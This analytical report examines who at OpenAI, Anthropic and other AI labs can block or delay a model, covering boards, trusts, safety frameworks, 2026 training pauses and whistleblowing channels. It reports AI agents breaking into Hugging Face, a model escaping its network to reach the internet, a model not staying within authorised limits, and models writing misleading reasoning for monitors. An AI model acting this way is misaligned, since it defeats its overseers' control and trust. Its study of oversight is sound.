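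Some people blame the directors' silence instead. Staff learned that their chief executive had lost his job for a lack of candour but heard nothing about a 52-page memo. WilmerHale found that the board had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed and the board inexperienced. The directors could reply that publishing the evidence would have exposed the colleagues who supplied it, and that a longer inquiry would have given Altman time to organise against them.

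Murati's testimony supports both accounts. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification, which suggests that the lack of one was hurting them even among people who shared their doubts. But she had supplied much of the evidence herself, and she still wanted Altman to stay. Khaleej Times quotes her as saying that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone who distrusted Altman could therefore want him back just to save the company.

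If the directors had explained their decision well on the Friday, they might have divided the staff and made the threat to leave much weaker. But an explanation would not have removed the job offers or saved the share sale. The directors probably needed a public case, a successor whom the staff would accept, and some assurance from Microsoft that it would not hire everyone who left, and they had none of these.

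### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. The foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them, so the other shareholders cannot vote in a board of their own. The company's board, rather than the charity's, now has the power to dismiss Altman. Nearly the same people, including Altman, sit on both boards, which limits the practical effect of this change.

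Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities, and their attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the conversion. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose it in return for a set of commitments.

Under those commitments, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. This is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which lets directors weigh the mission against profit. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

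The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in 2024, remains a committee of the foundation's board. It can require extra safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one within the risk limits of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for rating dangerous capabilities. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the board of OpenAI Group but may attend all its meetings. The foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, were not on the company's board.

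That is a real power to block, which very few dissenters have, and its holders do not need the chief executive's permission to use it. But two independent directors are a small minority on the foundation's board, and the committee's other members may also be directors of the company whose releases they review.

No public record shows the committee halting a release against management's wishes in 2026. In an interview shortly after the restructuring, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Even if OpenAI announced that it had postponed a model, outsiders could not tell whose decision it was. They would learn more from a few lines in an annual report on how often management had resisted a change the committee demanded than they do from the committee's formal power.

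Musk's lawyers argued at the trial that the for-profit company now effectively controls the charity. According to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk says the charity has been sidelined. OpenAI denied his claims and accused him of trying to harm a competitor. Musk does have that motive, and the foundation's right to appoint directors is legally solid. Still, the overlap between the boards makes it hard to see who at the foundation would challenge OpenAI Group. A director who thought the company was behaving recklessly would have to persuade colleagues who had approved its plans as members of the company's board.

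The attorneys general are in a better position to challenge OpenAI's chief executive. They hold no shares, and OpenAI's staff cannot threaten them by resigning. But they are elected politicians with many other cases, and they will learn of a dispute inside OpenAI only if the company or one of its employees tells them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

During the weekend of Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reports that he told all of them it could not. Anthropic had just set up a trust that would gradually gain the right to choose most of the board.

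Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which has no financial value and exists only to elect and remove directors. The number of directors it could elect would grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the increases were tied to milestones based on time and money raised. Founders and investors thus kept control of the board while the company was small and gave up their majority later.

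The trust is meant to have five trustees, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial stake in the company, so they would not lose money if a delayed release hurt the share price. OpenAI's staff did have a financial stake in their company in 2023 and stood to lose money if its value fell.

The trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* describes one such change, in which a former California Supreme Court justice joined as two founding trustees left. Investors cannot fill the trust with their allies under this arrangement, but employees have no say either. Because the trust consults management about every appointment, it is unlikely to choose anyone management finds intolerable.

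So far the trustees' best-known decisions have been appointments. They put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, on the board, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised his experience of getting new medicines approved in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is useful for judging when a risky product is ready, but it comes from running a large company that needs products to reach the market. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic would answer that the trust's stated requirements include safety expertise. How the directors it appoints would vote on a dangerous but profitable model is unknown, because no such vote has become public.

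### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have argued for years over whether shareholders could abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust if it became inconvenient. Its original terms included a failsafe that let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised Anthropic for not publishing the details. If the threshold was low, or if a few large investors could reach it together, the trustees could use their power only in ways those investors accepted.

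A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, gave a more reassuring reading of the company's charter. On that reading, the Class T shares last until the trust decides to convert them, and Anthropic cannot take away the powers they carry before then. The charter also required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a transfer of shares carrying half the votes or more. The post suggested that a 2% threshold might have been safer than 50%, since a buyer could otherwise gain a great deal of influence before the trustees heard about it.

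Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 changed the balance again. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of the company's prospectus, confirms that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's authorised members, which include any empty seats. If one of the trust's seats is empty, its directors may not be a majority of those currently serving.

Before the listing, the founders owned only a small minority of the company because they had sold most of it to raise money. Now their special share, called Class F, gives them a majority of the general votes, including those that elect the directors not chosen by the trust. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's weight adjusts automatically if Anthropic issues more shares. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four of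 them can decide. Dario Amodei cannot use the share alone, and in principle four of his co-founders could use it against him.

Those co-founders are unlikely to oppose Dario Amodei, though. They left OpenAI together, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes them as having stayed united since. One of them, Daniela Amodei, is his sister and chairs the board. Because Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a controlled company, the committee that nominates its directors does not have to be independent, and The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put her on it.

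The arrangement ends if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust keeps its right to elect most of the board, and ordinary shareholders elect the rest. Directors then serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer cannot replace them all at once.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and the employees, who have their own class of voting shares, can overrule the trust if they act together. If he is right, the listing has shifted the main threat to the trust from investors to the people the trust is supposed to supervise.

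If the trustees decided that Amodei was misleading the board, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to dismiss him, or replace those directors with others who would. Amodei's colleagues could then threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did. On Mowshowitz's reading, they could also vote with the founders to override the trustees, without anyone having to resign.

The employees' vote could also protect the trust. If the founders need their staff's support to overrule it, a few hundred unconvinced engineers might be able to block them, depending on how the votes are counted. This would give ordinary employees a say in who controls an AI company, which they almost never have. But it would help the trust only if employees sided with it against popular founders, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board.

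The listing has made one clear improvement, because a dissenting director at Anthropic can now create a public record by resigning. American securities rules require a listed company to announce a director's resignation within four business days and, if the director left because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, to describe the disagreement. Independent directors in China create a similar record by voting against a proposal.

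A trust can also be too strong. Fortune compares these bodies to the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, which kept authority over the ice-cream maker's social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states responded by withdrawing almost $1bn in pension money from Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried objects that the board's members could do as much damage to Unilever as they liked and were very hard to remove. If no one could remove an AI company's trustees, they could likewise harm others by blocking a valuable medical model for no good reason.

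In 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued but failed to stop the sale. An owner that cannot remove a board or trust may still be able to move assets beyond its authority. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff would similarly have moved them beyond the authority of OpenAI's board.

### Companies with a controlling owner

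Google DeepMind has no board of its own that could overrule its parent company, Alphabet. When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, they got Google to promise an ethics board. They later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet's own directors can dismiss its chief executive, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes and can replace the directors.

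At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls about 60% of the votes. The directors could legally dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to replace them. Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its status as a public benefit corporation and is now part of SpaceX. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's stock-market listing, which concentrated power in Musk's hands, with Anthropic's, which spread it among seven people.

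A researcher at any of these three companies who persuaded every independent director would therefore still need the consent of one or two people. This makes the outcome easy to predict when a dispute concerns something the controlling owner cares about. Such control can also make cautious decisions easier. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year and no shareholder could remove him for it, but a chief executive without that protection might not dare to.

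### The five tests applied

| | Block or delay | See the facts | Safe from removal | Reach someone who can overrule | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Yes, and could dismiss the chief executive | Mostly through executives; two of them supplied the case | In law, but staff and investors forced three directors out | Had the final say itself | One short statement; testimony years later |
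| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, can halt a release | Chair attends the company's board meetings | Foundation's board chooses the members | Foundation's board | Proceedings confidential |
| Anthropic's trust | Not directly; can replace most directors | Relies largely on the company | Trustees choose successors; founders and staff may be able to overrule them | Elects most of the board | Terms public; deliberations private |
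| Boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | By majority vote | Board papers | No, controlling shareholders can replace them | Nobody above the controlling shareholders | Must disclose resignations over disagreements |

All of these bodies depend on the company for most of their information. A trustee or director who meets executives a few times a year will rarely discover a fault in a safeguard without help. OpenAI's directors got their information in 2023 because two of Altman's senior colleagues were willing to collect evidence in secret, and most companies cannot count on that. A board's power to overrule the chief executive therefore does little for junior staff unless they can reach the board.

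Delaying a model is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so OpenAI's committee may find its power easier to use than the old board did. If it holds back a model for a month for extra testing, Altman keeps his job and the employees' shares keep most of their value. Few engineers would resign over the delay, so Microsoft would have no mass departure to recruit from. The committee could probably win several disputes of that size if its members were willing to have them. Permanently halting a model that the company depended on for income would be much closer to dismissing a chief executive, and the staff and investors who defeated the board in 2023 would have similar reasons to resist.

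## Can a safety team stop or delay a model?

Safety staff have a more formal role in decisions about a model than any other employees below the leadership. They test it, write up what they find and recommend safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules about what happens next, but these seldom give safety staff the power to make leadership delay the model.

### Who recommends and who decides

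OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Before a release, staff test the model for these abilities and write a report on the results. A model rated High could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Such a model needs safeguards before release, and a second report describes them and the remaining risk.

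Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework.

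Suppose the group finds that a model's safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak and recommends three more weeks of work. Sam Altman could agree, allow one week, or release the model the next day. If the group had a veto, he would have to wait until it dropped its objection. A weaker rule, barring any release before the group had reported, would still let it delay the release, but the filibuster clause rules that out as well.

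OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them, so it could quietly drop someone who objected too often. OpenAI says it keeps the terms short to bring in fresh perspectives. One argument for leaving release decisions with the chief executive is that the board can hold that person responsible, whereas a panel with a veto could block a useful model without being accountable to anyone.

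The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under OpenAI's original 2023 rules, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group sent its reports to leadership and the board at the same time. In the 2025 version, the group sends its recommendations to leadership. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports, but it needs to know there is something worth asking about before it asks for one.

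Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards its models require as they grow more capable. Under the 2024 version, staff reported on a model's capabilities to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether to go ahead. If they chose to proceed, they first had to show the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision and the feedback on it. The officer's duties included approving such decisions, but Anthropic gave this apparent veto to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders, who was already part of the leadership. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and weakened its pledge to pause.

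The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires staff to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A corporate council must find the safety case adequate before general release, so it can block the model. However, senior executives have led these councils, so a worried researcher still has to persuade the leadership.

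California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that skipped a promised review could be breaking the law. OpenAI's document under the act is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework. The act doesn't require any company to promise its safety staff a veto.

### When a rule does the blocking

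A written rule can stop a project even when no team has the power to. The highest rating in OpenAI's framework is Critical, which in cybersecurity applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that rating.

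On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model, Astra, might warrant a Critical rating. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and described the safeguards the company would use. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

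Because of the rule, OpenAI paused a good deal of work on Astra in August while it moved that work to more secure systems. But OpenAI wrote the standard its own model had to meet, and wrote it within weeks, when the product was nearly ready. The company could fairly reply that nobody could have specified good safeguards years before such a model existed, and that the rule required a halt only until those safeguards were specified. A safety team could use a rule like this to delay a model by a few weeks, but it would need a say in what counts as adequate to delay one for longer.

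### Two teams that OpenAI closed

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to that share and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team and said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do.

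The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only 20% of the computing power the company had in 2023. If that power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the total in 2026. The team couldn't get even that, because leadership controlled the chips, although Leike had a public commitment from the company and a co-leader who sat on the board for the first few months.

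Superalignment did research and had no part in approving releases, so its failure is evidence about safety teams' resources rather than their power to veto a release. But a team that can't run its experiments will have less to show the chief executive when it wants to change his mind.

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. It closed the team in February 2026, moved its handful of members to other teams and made its head, Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI called this routine reorganisation, and it may have been. Closing the team did not remove anyone's power to block a model. But leadership could close it, as it had closed Superalignment, without dismissing anyone, and rules against retaliation mostly protect people rather than teams.

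### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

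OpenAI's two main reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. It didn't say who made the decision. Leadership had presumably wanted the training to go ahead, since the company had planned it and complained of "great cost and delays". But a company whose agents have just attacked another business has plenty of reason to stop, even if no employee objects. In the inequality p × C > V, the attack lowered V, the value to leadership of carrying on, without anyone having to make a threat.

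OpenAI denied that its new measures were only a response to the attack. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said they were part of a wider tightening of standards as its models improve. The evidence about Astra fits this account because it came from OpenAI's own assessment. Safety staff may well have shaped how long the pause lasted and what had to change before training resumed, but there is no public sign that they started the pause.

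The next pause also followed an incident, in which a model in training got past the barriers around its network and reached the internet on 20 September. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's disclosures. OpenAI's leaders later wrote that the pause had set the company back against its competitors, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. That makes the pause more than a gesture, but it isn't a victory for dissenters, because the escape alone is enough to explain it.

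GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for a release that safety staff stopped. OpenAI had planned to offer it to the public in October, but on 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company was holding the model back to meet its safety standards.

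This case has several features that make influence believable: OpenAI had a plan, gave up a product to change it, and reportedly did so because of a test result. But the news came eight days after the network escape and a day before OpenAI signed a White House accord on safety controls, when releasing another model that misbehaved would have been unusually embarrassing. No one has reported that Altman wanted to go ahead and the testers stopped him. More likely, leadership learned something new from the tests and agreed that the model wasn't ready. Persuasion was apparently enough to stop this release. It is still unknown what OpenAI would do if leadership read the same results and wanted to release the model anyway.

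Anthropic has also delayed a model. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of building a model, to allow for more security. The delay was six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic said it had made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

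If so, the delay is better evidence of internal judgement than either of OpenAI's pauses. But outsiders can't check the claim, and the company did not say in its statement who proposed the delay or whether anyone resisted it. Dario Amodei may have wanted it himself. He published an essay in September on slowing the pace of AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, quoted it with approval. "The speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe," he wrote. If the two men agreed on the delay, it doesn't show whose view would prevail if they disagreed.

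### Who can press stop

Some rules OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack give staff more power than the advisory group has. Automated monitors now watch training runs and tests in which its stronger models use tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

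Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause, and the teams don't have to persuade an executive first. Under the release procedure, Altman can go ahead despite the advisory group's doubts. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth of what the monitored models use.

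The power is narrow, though. It can stop one run, perhaps for an afternoon, but it doesn't let a tester hold back a model that worries her for reasons no monitor has flagged. Its narrowness probably also makes it easy for leadership to grant. Pausing a run disrupts the business much less than cancelling a release, and few executives want their agents to attack another company.

For larger decisions, OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to outsiders. Requiring a review does not mean that the reviewers must approve the move. In its November account of the process, OpenAI wrote that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework had the group assess every release within the framework's scope, so "may" could mean that the group now has a smaller role, or it could just be imprecise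 wording.

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the shelving became public, that no large reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It described a full safety case, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. Such documentation would help safety staff even if they had no veto, because leadership would have to overrule a written argument rather than a vague unease.

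Documents help only if people cannot bypass them. Murati testified that Altman misled her about whether a model could skip OpenAI's internal safety board. If he did, the weak point was how models reached the board, rather than the board's expertise or formal powers, because a board cannot object to a model it never reviews.

### What safety staff can see

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives the test results and can ask for deeper studies or outside opinions. Other employees can request a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation, but only if they know the model exists, and OpenAI may leave out highly sensitive information.

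OpenAI's security rules restrict access to its most capable models to people whose jobs require it, sometimes with extra approval. This is reasonable, because a thief who copied a dangerous model could use it without safeguards. But the same restrictions can stop a safety researcher from examining another team's project. If each team sees only its own work, several people may each notice a small problem without learning what the others found.

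Before the July attack, OpenAI's monitoring focused on the training runs and internal uses that it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. A safety team with the power to veto any run would still have missed problems in those that weren't monitored.

Safety staff can lose their jobs over how they access or share information. Geo News (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, allegedly in part for giving confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, saying the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they have probably made other safety staff more careful about which files they open and whom they tell.

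David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, had resigned shortly before. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. This complaint differs from one about secrecy, because executives may see every test result and still assume that their engineers will fix the next problem as they fixed the last one. Better access to the facts would not help much in that case. Robinson worked close to these decisions, but he is one former employee describing colleagues he chose to leave. OpenAI has responded that it is strengthening its monitoring and working more with independent evaluators.

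Four outside organisations have since agreed to examine OpenAI's systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, source code and training data, and can talk to the engineers. Outsiders with that access could repeat an employee's warning without depending on the people they criticise for promotion, but OpenAI still decides what each of them sees. ITPro also reports that California has sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety, but no court has tested those claims yet.

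Models are becoming harder to inspect. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but Mills' sources described advanced models that hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A safety team with access to every file in the company might therefore still not know whether a model was safe.

On the five tests, the safety bodies with the clearest formal roles compare as follows.

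| | Block or delay | See the facts | Safe from removal | Reach someone who can overrule | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, leadership can decide without it | Test reports; can ask for more | No, leadership appoints members for a year | Board committee can require reports | OpenAI's reasons for major releases |
| OpenAI's on-call teams | Yes, for a flagged run | Automated alerts | Ordinary employees | No special route | No regular publication |
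| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | Apparently, by withholding approval | Capability and safeguard reports | A co-founder held the post | Board and trust received decisions to proceed | Summaries of reports |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 framework) | Yes, by rejecting a safety case | Safety case | Executives have led them | Alphabet's leadership | Some test results |

### Doubts about models that nobody has released

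On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The story drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could work out how to control such models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

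OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its pretraining delay and said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Its spokesperson also objected to treating release as the main danger, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The two dozen people who spoke to Axios are a small part of two companies that employ thousands, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The story doesn't establish how many of them work on safety or have seen the models' test results. Still, neither company denied in its reply that the debates were happening. Employees who were sure they could stop a dangerous release from inside would also have had less reason to talk to a reporter.

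Some of Mills' sources suggested keeping the most capable models inside the companies. That would settle the argument over release in the safety staff's favour, but it could also weaken their position, because much of their formal role begins when somebody proposes a release. OpenAI's framework covers important agents that only its employees use, and it requires safeguards during the development of Critical models. But its promises of public disclosure apply to major deployments, so outsiders might learn little about a model used only internally. The Hugging Face attack took place during internal testing, before any decision about release, so a veto over releases would not have prevented it.

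## What happens to a concern reported inside the company?

An employee who cannot stop a release can still report a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules for an internal channel, an official route for reporting concerns inside the company, such as a hotline or a named officer. To see how the two channels work, suppose a company's safety rules require a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a week before the model's release a tester discovers that nobody has run it.

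### A skipped test at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic posted the February 2026 version on its website in March. The tester would probably first mention the missing test to her manager or in a team chat. Her manager might order the test the same afternoon. But an informal conversation does not count as a report under the policy, so if he does nothing, nobody has a duty to investigate.

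She can make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an outside company, NAVEX, provides the reporting system. She can log back in with a password to add documents or answer questions without giving her name. But if only two people knew the test was missing, the investigator could probably guess who had reported it.

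The Responsible Scaling Officer investigates by default. In this case, he may have approved the release plan without noticing the gap, so he could be investigating his own mistake. The tester can ask for another senior leader to investigate instead, which avoids that conflict but keeps the inquiry within the leadership. Under the December 2025 version, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. An employee whose concern also involved Amodei's brother, the chief executive, might have hesitated to report it to her.

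Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on reports, and prompt notice when an investigation substantiates a report involving a material safety risk. The tester's report will therefore reach the directors before the release only if the investigator works quickly, confirms the breach and considers it serious. Otherwise the directors could hear about it up to three months later, in the next update. Anthropic may tell the public about a breach but does not have to.

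The duty to notify the board is still worth having, because it obliges an executive who has confirmed a serious breach to tell the directors. It doesn't help when an investigator wrongly dismisses a report, though the directors may ask about it at the next quarterly update.

### The same report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns, and the tester's report could be either. The policy counts intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies as misconduct and lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern. The category seems to depend on whether somebody skipped the test deliberately, which the tester may not know and only an investigation could establish.

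If OpenAI treats the report as misconduct, it aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns investigators, who collect documents, interview people and try to find out whether anyone broke a rule. They then agree on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The tester should get an update within 30 days. If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee. If her complaint had been about retaliation, OpenAI might also check on her 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

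If OpenAI treats the report as a safety concern, its Compliance team discusses it with experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. They may conclude that the right people are deciding. They may also pass the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline.

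If the Compliance team discovers that Sam Altman didn't know about the missing test, it can make sure he finds out, and he may well postpone the release. But if he already knew and had decided to go ahead, the review can end there, because the person entitled to make the decision made it knowing the test was missing. The process helps the tester persuade leadership but gives her no way to pressure it.

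OpenAI prepares its staff for that result by telling employees who dislike a decision to ask whether leadership made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice wherever people have to work together after losing an argument. But it also encourages employees to accept a decision because of how leadership reached it, even though a full debate can still end in a dangerous release.

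OpenAI's previous *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) had no separate process for safety concerns. OpenAI sent objections about business or policy choices, including product launches, to the teams responsible for those choices. A tester's complaint that a safeguard was too weak might have gone to the people who chose it. The current version is a considerable improvement because it gives her a separate team to complain to and a possible route to the board.

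One change goes the other way. The 2024 version's examples of reportable misconduct included any violation of company policy on AI safety, intentional or not. An accidentally skipped test would probably have qualified for an investigation then, and now it probably gets a review. If the mistake really was honest, OpenAI could rightly reply that a review suits it better, because nobody needs disciplining and the test just needs running.

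Colleagues can also use OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, to report dissenters. Reportable misconduct includes leaking to the media and setting up unauthorised communication channels. If several safety researchers started a private chat group to compare their worries about a model, a colleague could report them through the same hotline they might have used to raise those worries.

### Breaking a rule and disagreeing with one

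On the five tests, the three processes compare as follows.

| | Block or delay | See the facts | Safe from removal | Reach someone who can overrule | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, breach of the RSP | No | Senior leader investigates | Retaliation banned; anonymous hotline | Board gets quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed breaches | Public notice optional |
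| OpenAI, misconduct | No | Investigators collect documents and interview people | Retaliation banned; anonymous hotline | Audit Committee may hear of serious cases | None promised |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | No | Compliance team consults experts | Retaliation banned; anonymous hotline | Compliance team may pass it to the board's safety committee | None promised |

A skipped test is an easy case for both companies, because a written rule required the test and somebody can check whether it happened. Many of the most important objections are about the rules themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. Any employee who thought the change was reckless had no breach to report, because leadership had rewritten the rule instead of breaking it. A rewrite can even permit something that would have been a reportable violation the month before.

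AI companies commonly change their safety pledges, and a channel for reporting noncompliance cannot help anyone who objects to the change itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge of whether those changes were wise, but the companies did make them.

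OpenAI's safety category covers more than Anthropic's policy. It includes weak safeguards, gaps in testing and new risks from more capable models, so an employee can report that a model is dangerous even if everyone has followed the rules. The Compliance team then asks who made the decision and what they knew, but it need not decide for itself whether they were right. At Anthropic, an employee with the same objection would have to raise it with a manager or use one of the company's other policies. Anthropic had not published those other policies when AIWI reviewed its noncompliance policy.

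Neither company promises anything like the nuclear regulator's independent panels, which could settle whether a cyberattack test was demanding enough. A compliance officer could reasonably answer that her job is to check whether people followed the rules, and that a company could not function if any employee could reopen any policy. But executives could follow every rule and still put profit before safety, as some employees told Axios they feared.

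### What outsiders think of the policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies on reporting concerns, studied OpenAI's 2024 Raising Concerns Policy and made 13 recommendations. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary review of the new version, found that it at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received AIWI's findings, so it is unclear how many of the changes AIWI prompted.

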